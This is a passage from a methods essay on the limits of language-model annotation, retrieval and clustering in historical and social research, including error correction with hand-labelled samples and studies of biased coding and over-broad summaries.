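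The results probably differ in part because the senses of "Planck" refer to separate things, which writers discuss in different words, whereas the senses of "theory" shade into each other. Two words are too few to establish this, and both studies used models from the BERT family, which are small and old by current standards. A newer model might well separate the senses of "theory". But a clustering program returns tidy groups whether or not they match a word's senses. The researchers could tell success from failure only because they knew which distinctions they wanted and checked the clusters against them.

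### Defaults the user never sees

Many researchers will use embeddings without ever seeing one. In retrieval-augmented generation, a historian only has to type a question. Software then searches a collection for relevant passages, often by comparing embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. The model writes an answer based on those passages.

Suppose the software has cut the 1,000 letters into 4,000 passages and retrieves 20 for each question. The historian asks whether anyone in the second circle objected to the theory on religious grounds. The software returns the answer that nobody did, with quotations from three letters in which clergymen praise the theory. The historian checks the quotations and finds them accurate. But the model was given only 0.5 per cent of the passages. The passage that reads "I should not care to explain this to my bishop" may have ranked twenty-first, and checking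 the quotations would not reveal that the search had left it out.

Newer systems often search several times in different words, which should make such misses rarer. The historian still needs to know how the system searched and when it stopped. Simons and colleagues list other choices that easy-to-use systems make by default and largely hide from users, including how the software ranks passages, what standing instructions it adds to a prompt, and whether and how it processes the answer.

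Simons and colleagues describe a problem they call the accessibility–literacy trade-off. Generative models are easy to start using. Full-context models such as BERT, which produce embeddings and labels but are not designed to write prose, usually require technical setup, but once the pipeline is running, a researcher can often inspect its embeddings, clusters and cut-off points. The 2025 preprint described the trade-off mainly as giving up ease and versatility for control. The 2026 version argues that a generative model is easier to use, but that interpreting its output responsibly takes just as much knowledge.

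Coding agents change this trade-off. A historian can now ask one to build the BERT pipeline and have it running the same afternoon. The historian can still inspect the embeddings and cut-off points, but may not know that there is a cut-off point if they never had to choose one.

### An "analyst-bias-free" method

Market research has a slogan similar to the atlas makers'. The Japanese anthropologist Jiro Kawakita devised the KJ method, in which a team writes each piece of information on a card, groups the cards that feel close, gives each group a heading and maps how the groups are related. Kawakita called this "letting the data speak". People can manage only about 100 to 200 cards. *Computational KJ-Hō* (Ban, 2026) proposes a pipeline that would apply the method to far more material. A language model with extra training in marketing would divide interviews into segments, embed and cluster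 the segments, and write the headings.

Ban calls the approach "analyst-bias-free" in the limited sense that it is meant to exclude any expectation the analyst formed, before looking at the data, about how a particular project should turn out. Ban accepts that every trained model inherits premises from its data, does not claim statistical objectivity, and admits that the name is partly a branding choice. People would still set the objective, judge the output and decide what to do with it, and each finding would link to the remarks that support it.

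Ban wants to solve a real problem. Ban cites a project in which several analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies, and only 34 per cent of their results fully agreed with the original papers. An early test is also somewhat encouraging. A language model labelled 779 reviews of sake in about ten minutes, while people took 19 hours. Labels from GPT-4o mini led to the same three groups of reviews as the human analysis, though many individual labels differed.

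Ban distinguishes domain knowledge from analyst bias to answer the objection that experts would bring their preconceptions into the model by selecting its training examples. Knowing that "high price" tends to be a complaint and "premium" a compliment is domain knowledge, which the model should have, whereas expecting this year's customers to complain about price is bias. The training examples would contain no expectations about particular projects, and at least two experts would review each example. Ban treats the distinction as testable and proposes three ways to falsify it.

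The distinction is useful, but review by several experts removes only the errors they do not all share. If the whole profession misunderstands what customers mean by "premium", the mistake will pass review and shape every later clustering. Ban also says that the design excludes the industry's established theories and standards, which is hard to reconcile with training the model on trade journals and specialist books.

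An analyst's expectations can also influence the result after the first run. A historian who is sure that the second circle was hostile cannot steer the software while it groups the letters, but can change a setting and run it again until the groups look right.

### What a rerun can show

Defenders of pipelines can fairly answer that people are worse in several of these respects. Someone who reads 1,000 letters over three months gets tired, and may start counting teasing as criticism around letter 300 without noticing. Nobody can repeat that reading with only one rule changed. With a pipeline, the historian can keep the words that the first run deleted, or ask for eight clusters instead of five, and see by the evening whether the finding still holds. If the historian publishes the code and a log of every run, a critic can also see how many settings the historian tried before the one reported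 in the article.

Explicit methods also give opponents something to attack, which a historian's private impression of the letters does not. Porter describes how the railways and electricity companies made the Corps of Engineers explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend its discretion.

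Researchers can build further checks into the work. Simons and colleagues describe a study in which Zichert and colleagues used embeddings to trace the word "virtual" through a large collection of physics texts. Zichert's team also used grammar-analysis software to find which nouns "virtual" most often described, and compared the two results.

This defence is good when somebody does the checking, and it is stronger for some pipelines than for others. Simons and colleagues point out that embedding pipelines run on a researcher's own computer tend to leave more to inspect, while a generative model's work is harder to reconstruct. Its answers can also vary with the wording of the prompt, so researchers need to record the prompts, the model version and the retrieved passages.

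Whether all this makes a pipeline objective depends on what "objective" means. Daston's *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* shows that the word has several meanings with separate histories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* also distinguishes several. For pipelines, the important ones are that a result is repeatable, free of any viewpoint, and accurate. Anyone who properly measures the Eiffel Tower, the encyclopedia's example, will get 324 metres, so the result is repeatable. It still depends on a standard unit and on conventions for using the instruments, so it is not free of assumptions. It is accurate only if the tower is that tall.

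A pipeline can be repeatable if the researcher fixes the data, software, model version, settings and any random element. This is easiest with a model that runs on the researcher's own computer, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

Every pipeline reflects a viewpoint, because somebody chose the letters, the measure of similarity and the names of the clusters. A historian who reads the letters without software has a viewpoint too. According to the encyclopedia, the prospects of a "view from nowhere" are fairly slim for science in general.

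A pipeline's output may be accurate, but a researcher has to establish that by comparing it with something outside the pipeline, as the historian did by checking dates against the scans. Accuracy can also conflict with repeatability. A rule that leaves every smudged word blank gives the same transcription each time, but experts who guess at the words may be right more often, even if their guesses differ.

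The history of the thermometer shows that agreement between measurements does not prove they are accurate. In Hasok Chang's account, which the encyclopedia summarises, early thermometers used mercury, air or other substances and gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water. Nobody had a thermometer known to be correct to check them against. Investigators favoured air thermometers because these agreed best with each other, which made them reliable but did not prove that they measured the true temperature. Similarly, if the historian runs the pipeline 100 times and finds each time that 38 per cent of the letters are critical, the procedure is stable, but it may have wrongly counted politeness as agreement in every run.

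## How annotation choices change findings, and what validation repairs

A model that overlooks polite criticism will understate how critical both circles were. The historian may still learn which circle was more critical, provided the model overlooks as much in one as in the other. If it makes more mistakes about one circle, the extra mistakes can look like a difference between the circles.

### A gap made by the model

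Suppose that 20 per cent of the 500 letters from each circle, A and B, are critical and, for now, that everyone agrees which ones they are. The model finds 90 per cent of the critical letters in each circle. It also wrongly labels as critical 5 per cent of the non-critical letters in circle A and 15 per cent of those in circle B, whose members liked to quote the theory's opponents at length before answering them.

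| | Circle A | Circle B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that are critical | 100 | 100 |
| Critical letters the model finds | 90 | 90 |
| Other letters the model labels critical | 20 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| All letters the model labels critical | 110 (22%) | 150 (30%) |

The historian sees only the bottom row. A standard test gives the gap a p-value of about 0.004, meaning that if the model were equally likely to label a letter critical in either circle, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in 1,000. The historian would report that circle B was more hostile. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the test uses no information about the quotations, so it can't show whether the gap comes from hostility or from a habit of quoting.

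The model labelled 900 of the 1,000 letters correctly, but this 90 per cent accuracy doesn't show whether its errors differ between the two circles. A model that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other letters in both circles would be just as accurate and would report 26 per cent for each. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even a model with 95 per cent accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to the variables under study.

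Errors spread evenly across the groups being compared still shrink real differences. With the even error rates above, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8, and the historian would be more likely to miss it.

Annotation errors that fall unevenly across groups can distort an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. An annotator who mislabelled 15 per cent of records at random produced an estimate of 0.62. An annotator who was 93.6 per cent accurate, but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among the rest, produced an estimate of 0.37. A similarly accurate annotator with the opposite bias produced an estimate of 1.43.

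### Thirty-seven tasks, eighteen models

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They call it "LLM hacking" when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings produces a wrong conclusion. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. LLM hacking can also be deliberate, but a careful researcher can do it by accident with one sensible model and one sensible prompt.

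The team collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets that people had already labelled. One task was to decide whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, from small ones with about a billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled the texts using at least five prompts per task and produced 13 million labels.

Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran a regression on the human labels, repeated it with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and compared the conclusions. They distinguish four errors:

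- A Type I error is a false positive. The model's labels show a significant difference where the human labels show none, as with the letters.
- A Type II error is a missed effect. The human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
- A Type S error has the wrong sign. Both sets of labels show a significant difference, but the model's labels make the wrong circle look more hostile.
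- A Type M error has the wrong magnitude. The direction is right, but a gap of 6 points might appear as 12.

They combine three of these into a single measure:

LLM hacking risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The Type I rate is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels show no significant difference, while the other two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which those labels do show one. Dividing by two therefore gives both groups equal weight.

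| Source of labels | Type I | Type II | Type S | LLM hacking risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of hypotheses. The smallest did so for about half, which is hardly better than labelling at random. Random labels seldom create false positives, because their errors affect both groups equally. The models created false positives about a quarter of the time, so many of their errors must have affected one group more than the other.

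The 31 per cent depends on the mix of hypotheses tested, so it does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. The share would probably be lower in a field that mostly tests large, real differences. It also leaves out errors in the size of a difference, which were common. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 41 per cent on average.

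Baumann and colleagues also looked at what a dishonest researcher could do. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68 per cent of those with a significant difference, at least one combination reversed it. The 94 per cent figure is largely due to the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent error rate would produce at least one false positive 99 per cent of the time. The combinations here are not independent, since they all label the same texts, but a researcher who can try all 90 and report only one still has many chances to get the result they want.

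### Why accuracy and prompting gave little protection

The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to above 65 per cent, with some models, for judging ideology or how a text framed an issue. More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but in one task on essays, some labels scored 93 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

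Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to see what predicted the errors. The strongest predictor was whether there was a significant difference to find, which accounted for 57 per cent of the variation the regression explained. The task accounted for 21 per cent, accuracy for 8 per cent, and the style of prompt for less than 1 per cent.

That last figure covers only whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was, and the regression had already taken accuracy into account. It therefore leaves out any benefit a better prompt brings by making the labels more accurate. Baumann and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that rewording a prompt could change a model's accuracy considerably. All the predictors together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in errors, so a researcher could not have used them to tell which conclusions to distrust.

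A result close to the significance threshold was a useful warning sign. When the p-value from the human labels was near 0.05, the false-positive rate approached 70 per cent. In his blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card points out that this has more to do with the threshold than with language models. If human labels give a p-value of 0.051 and a model's labels give 0.049, the results are almost the same, but the model's result counts as a false positive.

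### Objections and newer models

Card finds the overall result convincing but questions how the team decided which conclusions were wrong. The team treated the human labels as correct, although a strong model may be more reliable than some crowd workers or students. About half the hypotheses were also artificial, with texts split by length or by whether they contained a certain word, such as "economy". That word could influence how a model labels a text, so splitting on it could make errors more common in one group than in the other. Card adds that almost any two groups of texts differ slightly, so many of the supposed false positives may be real differences that the team had too few human labels to detect.

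Baumann and colleagues had tried to make the human labels more trustworthy by removing texts on which annotators disagreed. This left many tasks with perfect agreement, which weakens another of their findings, that models were no safer on tasks where people agreed. They also report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. Card's objections mostly concern the size of the risk. We can see that different models and prompts gave conflicting answers from the same texts without knowing which answer is right.

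All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a retest with newer models is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same codebooks, the written rules for assigning labels.

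Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the seven studies where people agreed more, alpha averaged 0.61 among the three people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model except the oldest. In the other seven, alpha was 0.28 among people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the people.

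This makes it hard to count every disagreement with a human label as a model error. The comparison may favour the models somewhat, because the coders had no training in the tasks and GPT-5.5 helped to write the codebooks. More importantly for the historian, Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts and did not test whether the 14 studies' conclusions would still hold. High agreement does not guarantee a correct conclusion, since the model that produced the false gap between the circles agreed with the correct labels 90 per cent of the time.

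Yang and Wang tested whether using models as annotators changes a study's conclusions by having eight models relabel the texts from two published studies. One was a trial with 5,494 pupils, in which essay scores from trained people showed that a literacy programme improved writing by 0.44 on the study's scale. Every model's scores also showed an improvement, but a smaller one, between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores best matched the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

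In the other study, the original researchers had used crowd workers' labels and found that Russian state television linked Russian officials with good economic news more than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, led to the opposite conclusion. Pairs of annotators, human or machine, disagreed on 29 to 66 per cent of the news items. With so much disagreement, the crowd workers may have been wrong too, or the instructions may have allowed several readings.

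*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes how such reversals can happen. One model may be too lenient towards offensive posts, and another may label too many opinions neutral. A researcher who changes models halfway through a project could reverse the finding without changing anything else in the analysis.

Some results are much more stable. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2026) reports estimates of party positions on six policy dimensions. These typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92, and with a second run three months later at more than 0.95. Different open-weight (downloadable) models also gave consistent results. But political parties are much discussed, and a party's overall position is easier to estimate than whether one ambiguous sentence is a complaint.

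In tests on three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found that the choice of labels could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. They also object that critics often hold models to a higher standard than people. For example, an earlier comparison set several models against a single pool of crowd workers, who would vary less than several pools would.

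The best 2026 models probably lead to a lower rate of wrong conclusions than the 31 per cent that Baumann and colleagues found. But the historian could not tell from a lower average whether a particular model makes more mistakes about circle B, so somebody has to read some of the letters to find out.

### Correcting the count with 200 letters

Suppose the historian's 500 letters from each circle are a random sample of its surviving correspondence. The historian draws another 100 at random from each circle, reads and labels them, and has the model label them too. People should label such letters without seeing the model's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara observe in *Just Put a Human in the Loop* that reviewing a model's suggestions can affect the labels and any analysis based on them.

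Count a critical letter as 1 and any other letter as 0. The corrected estimate for each circle is:

average model label in the 500 letters + average of (human label − model label) in the 100 letters

In a typical sample from circle A, the historian labels 20 letters critical. The model finds 18 of these and wrongly adds 4 others, making 22. The average difference is minus 2 percentage points, so the estimate falls from 22 to 20 per cent. In circle B, the model again finds 18 but wrongly adds 12, making 30. The difference is minus 10 points, so the estimate falls from 30 to 20 per cent, and the gap between the circles disappears.

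A real sample would seldom match these numbers exactly. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is about 5.2 points for the corrected gap. It would be 5.7 points if the historian ignored the model and compared the percentages in the 200 hand-labelled letters.

The model has therefore helped only a little. Without it, the historian could reach the same precision by reading about 120 letters from each circle instead of 100. At 15 minutes a letter, the model saves about ten hours of reading, minus the time it takes to set up. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also advises that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for small projects.

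A better model would save much more reading. If it found 98 per cent of the critical letters and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others in both circles, the standard error would fall to about 3.0 points. Without the model, the historian would need to read about 360 letters from each circle to match that, an extra 130 hours of reading.

The correction for the letters is a simple case of the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The general method also works for medians and regression coefficients. It needs no assumptions about how the model works or where it goes wrong, and more accurate models give narrower confidence intervals.

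Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for social scientists called design-based supervised learning. The researcher sets in advance each text's probability of receiving a human label, then trains a statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts, such as the letter's date. The method uses this prediction for texts without a human label. For the others, it subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides the difference by the text's probability of receiving a human label, and adds the result to the prediction.

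Suppose each letter has a one-in-five chance of being read, and the prediction for one letter is 0.6. If the historian reads it and finds no criticism, the human label is 0 and the corrected value is 0.6 + 5 × (0 − 0.6), or −2.4. That value makes no sense as a label for a single letter, but over many repeated draws the letter would get 0.6 four times out of five and −2.4 the other time, which averages to the human label of 0. The historian can use the corrected values in a regression, for example to compare the circles while allowing for the date.

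Both methods depend on how the researcher picks the texts for people to read. The historian can sample long or difficult letters more often, as long as every letter has a known chance of selection and the calculation accounts for those chances. The first 100 letters in the box would not be a suitable sample, because they might all be from one year or one correspondent.

### What the remedies cost

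Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that use human labels. People labelled either a random sample, the texts on which a model reported the least confidence, or texts chosen by a program that predicted where the model was wrong. The researchers then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's, or used them to correct the model's. If a remedy involved a language model, they tested it with a randomly chosen model, with GPT-4o, and with the model that did best on the human-labelled texts.

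Mixing human and model labels was the least effective way to prevent false positives. If 100 letters have human labels and the other 900 keep the model's, most of the model's errors remain. False-positive rates stayed between 30 and 38 per cent with mixing, compared with about 10 per cent with 100 human labels and no model. A correction called confidence-driven inference lowered the false-positive rate to the usual 5 per cent with the same number of human labels, and design-based supervised learning also greatly reduced it.

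However, the corrections missed real effects much more often than mixing did, by up to 60 percentage points. With the letters, this happens because correction raises the standard error of the gap from about 2.8 points to 5.2, so only a gap of about 10 points or more is statistically significant. If circle B really were more critical by 8 points, the historian would detect the difference only about one time in three. Some of this loss of power comes from correcting the smaller standard error, which ignored the model's uneven errors and made the historian too confident.

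Using 1,000 human labels and no model worked best on average, with an overall risk of about 20 per cent. When only a few human labels were available, adding a strong model's labels sometimes lowered the overall risk, mainly because real effects are easier to find with more texts. The right choice therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. A historian announcing a new discovery should worry most about a false positive, while one looking for leads in the archive may prefer to risk some false positives.

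Card was surprised that the corrections did no better than human labels alone, since in theory they should usually be more precise. Card suspects a few bad cases distorted the average. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found more benefit from corrections. They measured how far estimated regression coefficients were from those obtained when experts had labelled every text, across four datasets and four language models.

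On average, prediction-powered inference was closer than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually closer still, but it did worse than human labels alone on a dataset about misinformation, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, and the historian's sample only just reaches that number.

The two studies measured different things. An estimate can be closer to the truth on average and still fall on the wrong side of a significance threshold, so a correction may do well in one test and poorly in the other. The benefit also depends on the model's accuracy, as the savings of 10 and 130 hours on the letters show. Both studies used models that are now old.

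Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that design-based supervised learning corrected the estimates but made them less precise. They recovered much of the lost precision by combining labels from several open-weight models before the correction. They still recommend correcting with human labels, because combining models makes results more stable but does not remove errors that the models share.

### When the human labels are wrong

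All these corrections move the result towards what the human labellers would have found. Suppose the historian hires an assistant who recognises every critical letter in circle B but misses a quarter of those in circle A, where critics were more courteous. The assistant's labels put criticism at 15 per cent in circle A and 20 per cent in circle B. The correction will replace the model's false gap of 8 points with the assistant's false gap of 5. If the assistant labels more letters, the standard error will shrink and the historian will become more certain of this false gap.

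Egami and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on accurate human labels. Chew and Williams (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of it, perhaps checking cases where the coders disagreed more often than others. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the coders' labels contained useful information.

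The method still needs someone whose labels count as correct. For subjective categories, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the expert procedure would give. If the expert also mistakes courtesy for agreement, the correction will reproduce that mistake.

Experts can disagree with each other too. Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to label texts from two of the 14 studies. The specialists agreed 93 per cent of the time on texts where the language models had agreed, but 60 per cent of the time on texts where the models had disagreed. Better instructions can settle some of these disagreements. When the team rewrote one study's codebook to add clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

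For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single percentage. The researcher gets the low end by counting every ambiguous text as negative and the high end by counting every one as positive. To avoid reading the whole collection, the researcher can use disagreement among several models to roughly identify the ambiguous texts, then correct the result by judging a random sample.

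Suppose 15 per cent of the letters in each circle are clearly critical, 75 per cent are clearly not, and 10 per cent could go either way. The share of critical letters in each circle is then between 15 and 25 per cent. If the ambiguous letters are polite refusals in circle A and teasing in circle B, a rule that counts teasing but not polite refusals as critical makes circle B's share 10 points higher than circle A's, and the opposite rule makes it 10 points lower. A historian could defend either rule, and labelling more letters would not show which one to use.

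## What a model's reading adds or leaves out

If a historian doesn't choose a rule for the ambiguous letters, the model's training determines whether teasing or a polite refusal counts as criticism, because the model has to give every letter a label. A model makes many more of these choices when it proposes themes or writes a summary, and they are harder to find because nobody has written down a category to argue about.

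### Themes nobody chose

In *AI Sprints*, Berry imagines a researcher who asks a model for the themes in a set of interviews about precarious work. The model returns "job insecurity", "financial stress", "wellbeing" and "work-life balance", and all four fit the interviews. Berry worries that they may reflect the management consultancy documents and self-help books in the training data. A critical sociologist would also ask who has power over the workers, which none of the four themes covers.

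Suppose one worker says, "They post the shifts on Sunday night, so I can never book a dentist." The remark could go under "work-life balance", as an example of juggling commitments, or under "control of working time", as an example of an employer keeping staff waiting. The quotation supports both headings, so checking it against the transcript would not reveal a problem. If the model uses only the first heading and the researcher then counts the passages under each one, control of working time will be missing from the results, and readers can't tell that nobody looked for it.

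Berry's example is hypothetical and includes no test of where such themes come from. A capable model will write a Marxist analysis of the same interviews if the researcher asks for one, so the management vocabulary is at most a default. Someone from a business school might choose the same four themes by default, but readers can look up where that person trained, and colleagues from other departments will object. A researcher who does not know the model's default has no reason to ask for an alternative.

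In *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, Beck, Cucinella and colleagues (2026) recorded five groups designing aids for stroke survivors, with one survivor in each group. GPT-5.5 then listed the ten considerations that mattered most to each design. For two of the groups, a researcher made the same kind of list before seeing the model's.

A group working on cycling discussed a man's lack of confidence on the road and his lack of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. The researcher titled this part of the discussion "Building up confidence", and the model titled it "Proprioception loss". The researcher's other headings included "That scary balance" and "Not feeling it", while the model's included "Strength requirements" and "Cognitive sequencing".

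Beck and colleagues checked the model's quotations, found them all genuine, and judged the agreement good enough to use the model for the other three groups. But one of their main findings is that the stroke patients moved the discussion away from professional assumptions and towards concerns such as fear and confidence. Clinical headings make that shift harder to see. However, one pair of lists is weak evidence, and the researcher also used some clinical headings, such as "Anticipatory posture reaction".

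### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Much stronger evidence comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), which analysed 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer. Their codes separated ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which are secular or religious values such as living with dignity.

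GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 applied 19 of the codes to machine-translated English transcripts. For each code, the prompt gave a definition and four worked examples with reasons. Ashwin and colleagues compared the results with those of iQual, a method they helped develop. iQual trains a separate small model for each code on the sociologists' labels.

GPT-3.5 agreed with the sociologists on 90.9 per cent of decisions and iQual on 96.9 per cent. These figures overstate how well both performed, because most codes were rare and it is easy to agree that a rare code is absent. The average F1 score, which excludes agreement that a code is absent, was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.54 for iQual.

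All three language models applied most codes too often. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but in GPT-3.5's labels the ratio was about 3. Suppose, for example, that 60 answers in 1,000 express a secular aspiration and 50 a religious one. A model that finds them all but wrongly adds 150 secular labels and 20 religious ones will report 210 and 70, a ratio of 3. Those results would make the parents seem far more secular than they were.

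Ashwin and colleagues also found strong evidence that the language models' errors on many codes were related to facts about the interviewee, such as refugee status, sex, education and income. For iQual, they found such evidence on one code out of 19.

These errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than hosts did, and there was no clear difference between parents of sons and parents of daughters. With GPT-3.5's labels, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents appeared to have lower ambitions for sons.

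Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models' readings reflect preconceptions from their training data, in which people like these parents seldom appear. That is plausible, but the study did not isolate the cause. The translation may also have removed clues. iQual had the advantage of training on hundreds of interviews coded by the sociologists whose labels it had to match, so it would have learned any habits they shared.

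The journal version, which Ashwin and colleagues published in 2025, also covers Llama 3. A 2026 model would surely make fewer mistakes, but somebody would have to code a sample of the interviews by hand to find out whether the remaining ones still depended on who was speaking.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Models can also change a finding by dropping the limits on it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. They selected four of the models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025.

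A conclusion counted as broad if it described patients in general instead of the patients in the trial, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. In one example, the original abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, and left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

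Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts had one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
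| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The accuracy instruction made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that it works like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

Experts had summarised the full articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 55 per cent of the models' would.

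A broad conclusion may still be true. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" was enough for a conclusion to count as broad, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the wider claim. By the same standard, 54 per cent of the 200 original abstracts had a broad conclusion. Press officers might also do worse than the *Journal Watch* experts. The tendency to broaden conclusions isn't built into language models either, because the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

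Historians also have reason to care about a claim's limits. Suppose an article reports that 12 of the 40 surviving letters from 1843 question a theory's mathematics. The summary "Contemporaries questioned the mathematics" is shorter and easier to remember, but it leaves out that the claim depends on 12 letters.

### Old words and present-day meanings

One of the letters might call the theory's inventor an enthusiast. Modern readers will probably take this as mild praise, but writers once commonly used the word for a deluded zealot. A good model can explain both senses if asked about the word, but otherwise it might apply the modern one.

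*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's labels for emotion and irony with those of a careful human reader, using a random sample of paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books in the original language. The labels often differed. A close reading traced the disagreements to historical context, the structure of the sources and the rhetoric of the period. In a separate exercise, a strong classifier became steadily less accurate as a language model rewrote prose in a more archaic style. Human readers can also disagree about irony in a pamphlet from the 1640s, so some of GPT-5.5's "errors" may be defensible readings.

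In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six language models used centuries of German texts to estimate how warm or cold the weather had been. The best result correlated well with the physical record, but all six models overestimated warmth, by an amount that varied by era. Correlation can miss this kind of error. Suppose a model rates every winter of the 1550s two points too warm on a ten-point scale and every winter of the 1950s correctly. It still ranks the winters within each decade perfectly, but if the winters of the 1550s were two points colder on average, its average ratings for the two decades are the same.

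The warm bias persisted when the researchers removed clues to a text's date. They offered two suggestions, which they had not tested. Words may have changed meaning, since a "severe frost" in 1550 may not have been the same as one in 1950, and human readers might make the same mistake.

A model can also leave out old words. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model generated entries for the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The entries used present-day vocabulary and contained no obsolete terms. The differences in word frequency were otherwise modest, and the experiment could not show whether the training data caused them.

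For *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful language through time, people reviewed a model's output after each of two prompting steps. The researchers decided against letting a model judge the words alone because of the computing time and because, they say, current models tend to treat words that are offensive today as having always been offensive.

A model's success with famous texts is a poor guide to its success with obscure ones. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) points out that training data probably include the literary classics, so a model may have memorised them, which hides how difficult the language is for it. A historian who tests a model on Michael Faraday's published letters may therefore overestimate how well it will read an unknown correspondent's letters.

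### Pronouns and a blind test

Models have done much better at some annotation that depends on context but has a checkable answer. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) compared more than 40 model set-ups with 73 students and crowdworkers. The task was to decide whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Some cases required reading the rest of the discussion. In one, the writer complained of being ignored by "them", and only an earlier comment showed that "them" meant a single artist.

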